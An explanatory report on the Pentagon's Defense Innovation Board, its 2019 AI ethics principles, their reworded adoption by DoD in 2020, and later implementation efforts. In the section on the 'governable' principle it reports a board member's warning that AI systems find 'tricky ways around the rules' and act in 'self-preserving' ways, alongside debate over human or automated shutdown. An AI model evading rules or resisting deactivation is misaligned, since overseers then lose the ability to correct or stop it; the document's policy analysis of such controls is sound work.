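# The Defense Innovation Board and the Pentagon's AI ethics principles

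## The Defense Innovation Board, 2016 to 2026

The Defense Innovation Board was a panel of technology executives, scientists and other outsiders that advised the US Secretary of Defense from 2016 until 2026. Its best-known work is an October 2019 report that proposed five ethics principles for military artificial intelligence: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, adopted the principles in reworded form in February 2020. The board could only make recommendations and had no power over what DoD built, bought or used.

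### How advice became policy

The board was legally a federal advisory committee, a panel of outsiders that a US agency sets up under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Roughly, the law lets an agency take organized advice from private people as long as the public can watch. Committees work under a written charter, announce their meetings, and meet in public unless an exemption applies, such as when the discussion involves classified information.

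Under the Defense Innovation Advisory Board's *Charter* (2016), which uses the board's original name, the board reported to the secretary and deputy secretary of defense, "who may act upon" its advice. The charter did not require them to act, or to explain why if they didn't. The board was also "discretionary", meaning the secretary had created it by choice and it would end after two years unless a secretary renewed it. Members were free in what they advised, but a DoD employee, the designated federal officer, called every meeting, approved every agenda and could adjourn at will.

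A study normally began with a request from DoD, and a subcommittee then did the research. The charter allowed subcommittees to report only to the full board, which had to discuss the findings itself. The board then voted in a public meeting and sent the result to DoD, which could "accept, modify, or reject" it, in the words of an account published by CSET, a security research center at Georgetown University. The board's first recommendations, in October 2016, instead grew out of a summer of visits to bases, ships and command centers.

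The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) describe the public meeting at which the board approved its AI principles. Twelve members met at Georgetown on October 31, 2019, five of them by phone, and in three hours they passed all six sets of recommendations before them "with all in favor". The AI principles had half an hour on the agenda, and the discussion kept returning to whether an AI system needs an off switch. The minutes put attendance at 477, counting 335 people who had signed up to come in person and 142 who watched online. Members of the public could speak for two minutes each, but only after the votes, and the rules barred board members from answering them. Their chance to influence the decision had come earlier, during 15 months of consultation in which, as CSET reported, the board heard from people across the whole range of opinion, including some who think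 no military use of AI is ethical.

### Why DoD created the board, and who sat on it

Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced the board in March 2016. DoD already had a panel that passed on good business practice from the private sector, and Carter wanted the same for innovation. The official release, carried in the Navy's technology magazine CHIPS as *DoD Announces Plans to Establish a Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016), said the board would advise on areas that Silicon Valley companies knew well: rapid prototyping, developing products in small, repeated steps, using data in business decisions, and cloud and mobile software. Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) adds a more specific complaint about the "valley of death" between a promising research program and a weapon that reaches soldiers.

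The same release said the board would not discuss military operations or strategy. The charter, filed six weeks later, contains no such limit, and by 2019 the board was proposing principles for AI in combat systems. That work was very different from prototyping and cloud software, and a panel chosen for management experience may not have been the right one to do it.

Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, chaired the board from the start. The members DoD announced in 2016 included Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Instagram chief operating officer Marne Levine, Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein and retired admiral William McRaven.

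Eight people from the 2016 list were among the twelve who voted on the principles three years later:

- Eric Schmidt, the chair
- Jennifer Pahlka, founder of the civic technology group Code for America
- Michael McQuade, a former research executive at United Technologies, who presented the principles
- Milo Medin, who had joined the board as a Google vice president
- Richard Murray, a control engineer at the California Institute of Technology
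- Adam Grant, an organizational psychologist at the Wharton School
- Danny Hillis, a computer designer
- Neil deGrasse Tyson, an astrophysicist

The other four were Daniela Rus, a roboticist at MIT; Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy pilot; Kurt DelBene, a Microsoft executive; and Mark Sirangelo, who had run a space business. The voters had plenty of engineering expertise, but Sunstein and McRaven, who might have brought a lawyer's and a commander's view of the text, did not vote.

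### What DoD did with other recommendations

The principles were one product among many, and the board's record elsewhere gives some idea of how far its advice usually traveled.

The board's largest project was a study of how DoD buys software (Software Acquisition and Practices, or SWAP), which Congress had ordered and the board finished in 2019. DoD's purchasing rules suited ships and aircraft, which have their requirements fixed and are then developed, bought and maintained, in that order. Modern software never reaches the last stage, because its makers keep changing it. The board wanted a separate purchasing route and a separate category of money for software, so that programs would not have to sort each update into "development" or "maintenance". At the October 2019 meeting a DoD official, Jeff Boleng, reported work on both, according to the Defense Innovation Board minutes. The board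 also revised its earlier advice on source code at that meeting. A year later DoD issued Instruction 5000.87, which created the software route. This is perhaps the easiest of the board's proposals to trace from recommendation to rule. It helped that Congress had asked for the study and that someone in DoD had the job of carrying out the proposal.

The board's influence on zero-trust security is harder to judge. Older networks put their defenses at the edge and largely trust whoever is inside. A zero-trust network is designed on the assumption that intruders will get in, and gives each user and device only the access it needs. The board endorsed the idea early, on the same day as the AI principles. In May 2021, the White House ordered every federal agency to move toward zero trust. DoD adopted a department-wide strategy in November 2022, with a target date of fiscal year 2027. Given the White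 House order, DoD might well have done this without the board.

In October 2016 the board also proposed an institute for the study of AI and machine learning. DoD set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018, and Schmidt later said that the board had "a little bit of a role in suggesting and promoting" it, as CSET reported. That modest wording seems about right, because DoD built an office to spread AI through the military rather than the research institute the board had proposed. DoD initially gave the JAIC the job of putting the principles into effect.

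Two later reports had less visible results. In July 2024 the board proposed a new under secretary of defense for international cooperation, who would lead work with allies on setting requirements and making equipment compatible (Albon 2024, *Undersecretary for international cooperation needed, DOD advisers say*). DoD could not have created the position alone, because federal law fixes the list of under secretaries. In January 2025, days before a change of administration, the board called for a bigger budget and more infrastructure for the Defense Innovation Unit, the DoD office that buys from commercial technology firms (Albon 2025, *Trump’s Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says*). A year later DoD reorganized the unit, aligning it more closely with other technology offices under the under secretary for research and engineering. Defense One reported that many observers welcomed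 the overhaul as a sign that DoD would buy more commercial technology. Outsiders cannot tell whether the board's report influenced the overhaul.

### Industry members and conflicts of interest

The people best able to explain Silicon Valley to DoD often worked for companies that sold to DoD or wanted to. The most obvious objection was to the position of Schmidt, who became chair while he was executive chairman of Alphabet. According to the CHIPS release, he and Carter jointly selected the other members, one of whom was Medin, a vice president at Google. Defense One lists large-scale cloud computing, which Google and Amazon both sell, among the board's recommendations that DoD later adopted. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested the company's work on Project Maven, a DoD effort to analyze surveillance footage with AI. Schmidt was no longer Alphabet's executive chairman by then,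 but he still chaired the Defense Innovation Board.

The safeguards against conflicts of interest were fairly general. Members served without pay, though DoD covered their travel. Under the 2016 charter, members from outside government were "special government employees", a status that brings them under federal conflict-of-interest law, and were to give their own best judgment "free from conflict of interest". The charter had no clause about contracts or procurement. The minutes of the October 2019 meeting record no member stepping aside from any of the six votes.

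Defenders of the board could reply that it was meant to bring in such people. The charter asked for members who had led large private companies or had brought new technology into large organizations, and Carter said he wanted DoD to think outside its "five-sided box". A panel with no ties to industry could not have told DoD much about how industry works. The board also voted in public, and DoD could refuse anything it proposed.

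This answers the complaint that executives sat on the board at all, but it is a much weaker answer to the narrower complaint that the chairman of a company with business before DoD helped choose his fellow advisers. Carter could have taken Schmidt's advice on software without letting him help pick the other members. The concern is weaker for the AI principles than for cloud computing, because the principles favored no product or supplier. Technology companies arguably stood to gain from rules that might reassure their own engineers after Maven, but many people with no commercial interest also wanted such rules.

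### Two clear-outs and a merger

The board's link to the secretary weakened after 2016, when it reported directly to the secretary and deputy secretary. When DoD renewed the charter in 2020, it routed the board's advice through the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the Department of Defense renewal notice. In early 2021, the new defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, ended the terms of members across DoD's advisory boards and ordered a review of which boards to keep. The Defense Innovation Board survived the review and resumed open meetings under Michael Bloomberg, the media executive and former mayor of New York. GovCIO Media's *Talent, Resource Shortages Hinder Defense Innovation* reported that members heard from the Air Force and a new DoD office for strategic investment at the second of these meetings.

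In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth again dismissed the members of DoD's advisory boards as part of a review. Dismissing outside advisers had become a habit of new secretaries from both parties. The people who wrote the AI principles had no standing role in how DoD carried them out, and after 2021 they no longer had board seats they could use to ask about it.

On January 29, 2026, Hegseth approved merging the board with the Defense Science Board, a 70-year-old panel that had mostly studied technical military questions. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) presented the change as a break with an era of "indecisive overlapping groups". MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Emil Michael, DoD's chief technology officer, promised "clear answers, not more bureaucracy". The legal steps followed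 in February, when the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Department of War Federal Advisory Committee-Science, Technical, and Innovation Board* (2026) announced that the department would terminate both old boards once the new one existed.

The Defense Innovation Board's first charter allowed 15 members and an operating budget of $600,000 a year. The Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Charter*, filed on February 25, 2026, allows 40 members and about $7.1 million a year, though the new board also has to do the science board's work. The new board reports through the under secretary for research and engineering and takes up questions only when the under secretary, the secretary or the deputy secretary assigns them in writing. Its charter is stricter about conflicts of interest than the 2016 charter because it forbids any assignment that would involve members in a procurement.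 That rule would not have applied to the old board's advice on cloud computing, which concerned a whole market rather than a single contract.

By May 2026 the new board had 33 members. The list published by the Department of War includes none of the twelve people who voted on the AI principles. Eight members are listed with a retired officer's rank, and others are former senior officials, including former acting defense secretary Christopher Miller. The board still has ties to industry. One member, Tom Mooney, works full time for the contractor Parsons, according to George Washington University's *EEM Grad Tom Mooney Appointed* (2026). A former senior defense official complained to Defense One that the first appointees were all white and mostly male, which the official thought would reduce the board's credibility with the public.

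Defense One also asked DoD in February whether the new board would meet in public, as the innovation board had, or in private, like the science board, and got no reply. The charter calls for open meetings unless an exemption applies, but DoD closed all three meetings it announced in April. The first, set for May 12 to 14 in Huntsville, Alabama, concerned a missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), the classified material was so "intertwined" with the rest that DoD could not separate the two. For the same reason, DoD closed a June meeting on the same subject and a July meeting at which members were due to vote on their findings, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026).

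The contrast with October 2019 is not quite fair, because a missile range is a more secret subject than an ethics code. The old board also met in closed session sometimes, but in January 2018 it followed a closed session with a public one and voted there, according to Air University's *Defense Innovation Board Approves Recommendations at Quarterly Meeting*. The new board could do the same, at least for conclusions that are not themselves classified. As of early December 2026, it is not known to have met in public.

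The Science, Technology and Innovation Board, which succeeded the Defense Innovation Board, has no known publications on AI. Its *Current Efforts* (2026) lists two studies (the Kwajalein study and one on how DoD should organize software delivery) and two standing subcommittees. One subcommittee's remit includes emerging technologies, which could cover AI, but no assignment deals specifically with AI or the ethics of its use. The board's web page of its predecessor's work, *Defense Innovation Board Products*, includes seven working papers on software from 2018 and the terms of reference for two studies from 2025, but not the report on AI principles.

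## How the board wrote the five principles and what they require

### The request and the study

DoD asked the board for AI principles in July 2018, a few weeks after Google said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to identify suspected militants. Some 4,000 Google employees had signed a petition against the company's part in the project. Google also promised never to develop AI for weapons. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, traced DoD's request directly to this protest. He argued that DoD needed Silicon Valley's engineers and feared that more of them would refuse to work for it.

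Officials gave a broader reason. Brendan McCord, who ran machine learning at DoD's office for commercial technology, announced the request at a board meeting in Mountain View, California, where Google is based. DoD had just sent Congress an AI strategy that promised leadership in military ethics, according to C4ISRNET's *For DIUx, the future of AI is more than JAIC* (2018). The two explanations are largely compatible, since the board later listed public trust and DoD's weakened ties to universities and companies among its reasons for acting.

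McCord expected the principles that year, but they took 15 months. Eric Schmidt, the chair, gave the job to the science and technology subcommittee, whose members wrote the text with Heather Roff, an outside expert who had published on human control of autonomous weapons. They held closed roundtables at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford between January and April 2019. The guests included the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Dario Amodei (then at OpenAI), an organizer from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and an adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross.

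The board planned a public listening session alongside each roundtable. It had to cancel the Harvard session because a government shutdown had closed the Federal Register, where the law required it to announce the meeting. At Stanford, each speaker had up to five minutes, and the board took written comments until a month before its vote, according to VentureBeat's *The U.S. military wants your opinion on AI ethics* (2019). *AI Principles*, the board's report on the study, counts more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments.

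More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials, who would have to work under the principles, also "cross-examined" the draft. The board held a classified "red team" session, in which participants look for ways a proposal could fail, and a tabletop exercise, in which they talk through invented scenarios. By the end, the board had cut 25 draft principles to five, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*.

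The consultation was unusually wide for a military policy, though it is hard to see what the strongest critics changed. Some wanted an advance ban on autonomous weapons. The board mentioned them in a footnote and proposed no ban. Klare reported that the Arms Control Association had asked for human control over all weapon systems, and for autonomous systems to shut down automatically if they lost contact with their operators. Neither demand appears in the text. The board wrote in its conclusion that it had not designed the principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities", which more or less ruled out a ban. Friendlier comments came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Its *FLI Comments to DIB on AI Principles for Defense* (2019) called the board's role "a critical next step".

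### Responsible, and the meaning of "appropriate"

The board held that DoD already had an ethical framework in the Constitution, the law of war and its own rules. The new principles were to cover only the ethical issues that AI adds, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019). A long supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* explains each principle.

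"Responsible" means that people exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" over AI and answer for what it does. The board reasoned that a machine cannot take the blame because it has no legal or moral standing. In its account, responsibility before any fighting lies with the people who design, buy and test a system and train its users. During a war it lies with commanders and operators, who can fairly be held responsible for a system only if they have trained on it and have adequate information about its behavior and their situation. Afterwards, DoD can hold individuals to account under military law, and the United States answers as a state for breaches of international law. The board also noted that the government protects some suppliers from liability when their products harm third parties, which may encourage them to take more risks.

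The phrase about judgment comes from Directive 3000.09, DoD's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires DoD to design such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) describes this as a requirement for humans "to be in control", which is stronger than the directive's wording. The board applied the phrase to all of DoD's AI, most of which has nothing to do with weapons.

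Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who had attended one of the board's roundtables, told the Associated Press that "appropriate" was "open to a lot of interpretations". She worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project". The board already had a reply, taken from a statement at international arms talks in 2016, in which the US delegation said it chose the word because no "one-size-fits-all" standard exists. The right level of judgment depends on what a weapon does, how its operator can control it, how close civilians are and how quickly conditions may change. For example, a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea leaves a person almost no time to decide and endangers few bystanders, unlike a drone that hunts for vehicles in a town.

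This is a good argument against setting one level for every system, but it does not explain why DoD should leave the level unstated for each system. DoD could have told every program to write down how much human judgment its system needs, using the delegation's factors, and had someone outside the program check the answer. The directive comes closest, because it requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons. The principle covers far more systems and has no such step, so the people who build and use a system may also decide what is appropriate. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* noted that the board did not try to clarify the phrase and simply called it "a standard to continue using".

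The board was more concrete about the risk that two opposing AI systems could escalate a crisis faster than officials can look for a way out. It suggested copying the circuit breakers that halt stock trading when prices pass a set threshold. Military versions might cap the force a system can use, keep AI cyber systems separate from one another, or require extra authorization for some operations.

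### Why "equitable" and not "fair"

The board proposed that DoD take deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people. AI researchers usually call this goal fairness, but the board chose the word "equitable" because the military wants an unfair advantage over its enemies, partly to deter them from starting a fight. "In many cases the Department of Defense should not be fair," said board member Michael McQuade, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Defense Innovation Board unveils AI ethics principles for the Pentagon*. The Pentagon's leaders rejected the word "equitable" in 2026.

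The board expected this principle to matter more outside combat. DoD already intends to harm its adversaries, when the law allows, and using AI to do so does not change the rules. Most of the board's examples therefore come from office work. Software that recommends officers for promotion could learn prejudices from old records and repeat them. An experimental Amazon recruiting tool had favored men, apparently because most of the past applications it learned from were men's, and Amazon had dropped it. In Idaho, a judge had ruled that the state's automated formula for disability benefits violated due process, though the board admitted that the formula may not have been AI. The board wanted DoD to give its staff a way to dispute evaluations made by software.

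The board's reasoning about combat deals with harm that DoD intends, but the worry about bias in combat is mostly about mistakes. If targeting software misidentifies civilians from one group as fighters more often than civilians from other groups, the bias could kill people. According to Klare, the Google protesters had raised bias in target identification, among other issues. The board did not ignore it. The proposed text was better than the board's guess about where it would matter, because it names combat systems and the supporting document says that some bias is desirable, such as a bias toward hitting the right combatants and sparing civilians.

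### Traceable and reliable

"Traceable" is mostly about records. The board recommended datasheets for datasets, an idea from the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues. A datasheet records how and when someone collected the data, whom or what it covers, how they cleaned and labeled it, and which uses would be unsuitable. Once a system is in use, DoD could feed it hypothetical cases automatically and keep the results as a history of its behavior. It could also log who used the system and for what purpose, which would help catch people using it for jobs it wasn't meant to do. Small battlefield devices may not have room to store such records, so the board suggested research on that tradeoff.

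The proposed wording was less practical than these suggestions. It said DoD's "AI engineering discipline" should be advanced enough for technical experts to understand the department's AI systems. That standard applies to a whole profession, so it would be hard to show that any single program had violated it.

"Reliable" means that each system has a defined domain of use and that DoD tests it within that domain for as long as the system exists. Ordinary testing compares a finished product with its specification, but a system that keeps learning after it passes may no longer behave like the version that was tested. Freezing the model before deployment helps, but testers still need new methods, and every update with fresh data produces a new model to check. Some predictive systems have no known right answer to compare with the output. The board conceded that adequate testing "may in fact be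 impossible" when several AI systems work together, because there are too many possible situations.

The board proposed testing and assurance throughout a system's life, while admitting that for some systems this was still a research problem. It tied the amount of assurance to the risk, so software that puts nobody's life, well-being or property at risk might need little or none, and a system with lives at stake would need much more. Taken literally, this would keep continually learning systems out of dangerous jobs until test methods improved enough. The board did not say this outright, but it did write that DoD should not use a system if deploying it fully could lead to unintended harmful outcomes.

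### Governable, and the off-switch debate

The last principle assumes that AI systems will fail, sometimes in surprising ways. The board wanted designers to catalog the likely failures, including enemy manipulation and changes a system makes to itself. Designers should also be able to isolate a faulty part so that the rest keeps working. When a system detects that it is outside its domain of use, it should ask a human for guidance or stop. Interrupting a system that learns can distort what it learns, but the board cited research in which learning agents could still reach optimal behavior despite interruptions from their operators.

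The version that went into the public meeting of October 31, 2019, called for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behaved in unintended ways, but did not specify whether a person or a machine should do this. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) printed that version in full.

Board member Danny Hillis objected by phone that AI systems develop behavior their designers can't easily predict. He said he had seen them find "very tricky ways around the rules" and that some of this behavior was "kind of self-preserving". He wanted an explicit statement that a human could deactivate every DoD AI system when necessary, according to Defense Daily (2019). Schmidt offered a compromise, under which either a human or an automatic system could deactivate a system. The members accepted this and approved the principles unanimously.

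News reports differ on what the board had agreed. VentureBeat quoted an amendment that mentions only human disengagement, which would have given Hillis what he wanted. The final report has "human or automated disengagement or deactivation", so a system with only an automatic cutoff would comply. McQuade told reporters afterwards that whether people or machines do it is "probably not as relevant" as making sure it happens. Another member, Milo Medin, said an automatic cutoff might be separate hardware that monitors the software and prevents it from ever taking certain actions.

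The board could have required both a human switch and an automatic cutoff wherever both were practical. Speed is a serious argument for the compromise, and the debate seemed to center on it, according to Brookings. A system that has to be slow enough for a person to step in may be useless for its purpose, and an automatic cutoff might stop a runaway cyber weapon long before a person could. This is a reason to add an automatic cutoff, but it does not explain why a system that leaves time for a human to act should be allowed to go without a human switch.

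In a footnote, the board gave another reason. DoD already has weapons without AI that it "cannot turn off or call back after a certain point", and a higher bar for AI "could constrain the Department". The board conceded in the same footnote that fears of AI learning to disobey are "not unreasonable". The comparison is partly fair, because nobody can recall an artillery shell either. But gunners know roughly where a shell will land, and Hillis's point was that designers often don't know what an AI system will do.

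The final wording also covers only systems that show unintended behavior. An officer might need to stop a system that is working as designed, for example because a ceasefire has begun. Hillis's version would have covered that case.

### From the proposed text to the adopted text

The Department of Defense (DoD) adopted the principles on February 24, 2020, with changes to all five. The table compares the board's final wording with the text in DoD's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

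| Principle | Proposed, October 2019 | Adopted, February 2020 | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" exercise judgment and answer for development, deployment, use "and outcomes" | "DoD personnel" exercise "judgment and care" and answer for development, deployment and use | Adds care; drops outcomes and people outside DoD |
| Equitable | "Avoid" unintended bias that would cause "harm to persons" | "Minimize" unintended bias | Covers more kinds of bias, but asks for less and no longer mentions harm |
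| Traceable | "Technical experts" understand the technology | "Relevant personnel" understand it | Can include commanders and operators |
| Reliable | A well-defined "domain of use"; systems "tested and assured" for "robustness" | "Well-defined uses"; systems "subject to testing and assurance" for "effectiveness" | Puts less weight on unfamiliar conditions |
| Governable | "Human or automated" shutdown of systems with "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Ability to shut down systems with "unintended behavior" | No longer mentions a human or escalation |

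Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the JAIC, attributed most of the changes to lawyers and said the text kept "the spirit and intent" of the board's version, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). Some of the changes strengthened the text. "Will" replaced "should" in all five principles, which turned outside advice into a commitment by the department. Shanahan correctly cited "relevant personnel" as a case where DoD went further than the board. DoD also applied that duty to the systems instead of to the state of engineering, which makes a failure easier to identify.

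The loss of "outcomes" is probably the most serious change. A commander can use an unpredictable system carefully and still get a terrible result, and the board's text made clear that someone remained responsible for that result. The adopted text makes DoD staff responsible for using the system, but it is less clear who is responsible for the results. The law of war still applies, but it does not cover a promotion system or a hospital scheduling tool. The word "care" partly makes up for the loss by requiring people to be careful as well as to make a decision, but it covers only their conduct.

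The new wording on bias drops "harm to persons", so DoD has to look at bias even when nobody is hurt. But the text no longer gives the reason for the duty or any way to tell which biases matter most. The new wording also replaces "avoid" with "minimize", which is more realistic but makes it easier to argue that whatever bias remains is acceptable.

"Robustness" means that a system keeps working in unusual conditions or when an enemy tries to fool it. "Effectiveness" means that it does its job, though it might do so only on a test range. A "domain of use" can include the place and conditions, while a "use" may mean only a purpose, such as spotting vehicles.

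The adopted shutdown clause is almost word for word the draft that Hillis objected to, without the phrase "escalatory or other". Logically, it differs little from the board's compromise, which already allowed a purely automatic cutoff, and "unintended behavior" includes escalation. But the clause no longer mentions a person stopping a machine, which Hillis had wanted to make explicit. Explaining the clause in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, Shanahan said "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a system, without specifying who or what would do it.

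## How the Pentagon put the principles into practice

### From a memorandum to 64 tasks

Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed the memorandum adopting the principles on February 21, 2020, three days before DoD announced them. The JAIC coordinated the work and could write guidance and run training, but it had no general power to stop a project that ignored the principles. The Army, Navy, Air Force and other parts of DoD controlled their own programs and budgets.

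Much of the early work of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was persuasion. In September 2020 it hosted the first meeting of the AI Partnership for Defense, a group of friendly militaries, and devoted it entirely to responsible AI. According to a fact sheet from the JAIC's successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2022), the center was also looking for points in the buying process where DoD could check AI products against the principles.

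The Department of Defense (2021) turned the principles into a program with *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*, a memorandum that Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed on May 26. The principles describe what an AI system should be like. Hicks added six "tenets" about what the department should do to get such systems:

- Governance: set up oversight in each part of DoD and at the top.
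- Warfighter trust: train users, test systems, and monitor them in real time.
- Product and acquisition lifecycle: develop tools and policies for managing risk from purchase onward.
- Requirements validation: write Responsible AI into the official lists of what a new system must do.
- Responsible AI ecosystem: work with universities, companies and allies.
- Workforce: hire, train and keep people who understand the subject.

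Hicks also created the Responsible AI Working Council and told 16 groups of offices to send it someone with the rank of colonel or the civilian equivalent. The list was well chosen because it included the general counsel, the inspector general, the comptroller and the director of operational testing, whose offices can all make trouble for a badly run program. But Hicks assigned the council to write plans and recommendations rather than to approve or reject projects.

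Offices had 14 days to name their members, and the council had 150 days, until late October 2021, to finish an implementation plan. The memorandum contains no penalty for missing a deadline. DoD published the plan, the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, in June 2022, about eight months late.

The pathway divides the six tenets into 64 tasks, or "lines of effort", and assigns each to an office. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, describes how DoD split the work. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the guidance and policy. DoD's services, agencies and commands, which it calls "components", carry out most of the work and have to find the staff and money themselves.

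One of the first tasks DoD finished was having each component name a Responsible AI lead. In April 2026, almost four years after the pathway came out, CDAO records still listed 29 of the 64 tasks as unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The count is a rough measure of progress, because naming a lead is much easier than building a way to test AI. Like the memorandum, the pathway has no penalty for an office that falls behind.

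### Worksheets and a medical test case

The Defense Innovation Unit started earlier and on a smaller scale. In March 2020, a month after Esper's memorandum, it began applying the principles to its own contracts with technology companies, according to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*. In November 2021 it published guidelines with worksheets for planning, developing and deploying a system. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped write the guidelines. A spokesperson called them "highly prescriptive and rooted in action", as quoted in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021).

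The unit described two trial runs in its report *Responsible AI Guidelines in Practice*. *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"*, a summary by the technology vendor Quantifind, identifies one as a healthcare project with Google, Jenoptik and Enlitic. While working through the questions, the team saw that the system, which analyzed medical images, could endanger patients with rare conditions, and added new tests.

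The danger is easy to miss because a model learns from examples, and there are few examples of a rare disease. The usual accuracy score can hide the problem. If one scan in a hundred shows a rare disease, a system that misses every such scan can still be right 99 percent of the time.

The principles are much less vague when a team applies them to a case like this. "Equitable" is the reason to check whom the system's errors affect. To meet "traceable", the team would need to know how many rare cases the training images contained. To meet "reliable", it would measure the error rate for those patients separately, and to meet "governable", it would give doctors a way to stop using the system if it kept missing them.

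This is good evidence that asking the questions can reveal a problem before a system hurts anyone. It is weaker evidence about DoD as a whole, because the unit chose its own examples and held the contracts, which put it in a good position to insist on answers. Medical images are also a favorable case, because doctors can often establish later what a patient had, while a targeting team may never find out whom it misidentified.

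In November 2023 the CDAO put a longer process online for the whole department. The Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* promises "concrete benchmarks for each use case", and its *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* explains how a team develops them. The team first describes the conditions in which people will use the system, then works out what the system must do in those conditions, and finally turns each function into a technical specification. For example, "find trucks at dusk" might become a minimum detection rate for images of a given brightness. The phrase "well-defined uses" is too vague to test, but a tester can check that rate.

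The toolkit also has questions about risk, including whether anyone has assessed the full range of things that could go wrong. The project's own team answers them. DoD offers the toolkit as a resource, so a team that skips it does not automatically lose its funding or its permission to deploy. Some teams could not use it at all. According to the news site Bot Mutiny, a Marine Corps response to GAO's survey noted that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment (*Pentagon Responsible AI*, 2026).

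### The revised directive on autonomous weapons

Weapons are the exception, because some need approval before they can go ahead. Under a revision of Directive 3000.09 that Hicks signed in January 2023, a component that wants to build an autonomous weapon must get approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding it, unless an exemption applies. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

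These reviews date from the 2012 version. The revision added a requirement that any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon be consistent with the five principles and the 2022 pathway. This put the principles in a formal directive, which is harder for an office to disregard than a memorandum, and senior officials can now refuse a weapon during the reviews if it fails to meet them.

The reviews cover only a small part of military AI. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected are exempt, as are some supervised defenses against incoming missiles. The three officials may therefore never review software that picks out possible targets for an operator, even if the operator has only seconds to check them. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

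### What became of the board's twelve recommendations

The board expected that principles alone would not be enough, so its 2019 report also made twelve recommendations, most of them addressed to a particular office. DoD has clearly carried out one of them. None of the other eleven can clearly be called "not done", though several of the partial results fall far short of what the board asked for.

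| Outcome | Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Done | 1. Make the principles official | Esper's 2020 memorandum, Hicks's 2021 memorandum and, for weapons, the 2023 directive |
| Partly done | 2. Create a senior AI steering committee under the deputy secretary | Hicks created a working council at colonel's rank |
| Partly done | 3. Develop AI engineering as a field | The Defense Innovation Unit worked with Carnegie Mellon on engineering guidelines |
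| Partly done | 4. Train staff at every level | DoD defined AI job roles but did not finish identifying its AI workforce |
| Partly done | 7. Define benchmarks for reliability | Teams that use the toolkit set benchmarks for their own projects |
| Partly done | 8. Improve test and evaluation | Hicks ordered a testing framework with real-time monitoring, but some projects have no clear plan to monitor |
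| Partly done | 9. Sort DoD's uses of AI by risk | The toolkit has risk questions for each project |
| Partly done | 10. Check that DoD applies the principles | Hicks told the JAIC to assess and report on progress, and the CDAO tracks the 64 tasks |
| Partly done | 12. Hold an annual conference on AI safety | The JAIC brought allied militaries together to discuss responsible AI |
| Unclear | 5. Study how AI affects deterrence and escalation | Hicks's memorandum does not order this research |
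| Unclear | 6. Fund research on making AI results reproducible | Hicks's memorandum does not order this research |
| Unclear | 11. Start a university research program on AI safety | Hicks called for work with universities in general, without ordering a program |

The steering committee and the risk taxonomy probably mattered most. The Defense Innovation Board wanted the committee to keep DoD's AI projects consistent with the principles. A group that reports to the deputy secretary can settle a dispute between the Army and the CDAO, while a group of colonels would mostly have to pass it upward because none of them can tell a general to change a program.

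The taxonomy would have ranked DoD's uses of AI by their ethical, safety and legal risks, so that mature, low-risk tools could spread quickly while dangerous ones got more scrutiny. The toolkit helps a team think about its own risks, but it doesn't help a small central office decide which of several hundred projects to look at first. The board had given the job to the JAIC because someone has to compare projects across the department.

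The proposed university program would have used an existing type of DoD grant for interdisciplinary research to study AI safety, security and robustness. Hicks's memorandum does not mention the program, but DoD could have funded similar work another way. DoD more likely fell short on the conference, because the board wanted "a diverse array of internal and external voices" and a meeting of allied militaries leaves out most of the external ones.

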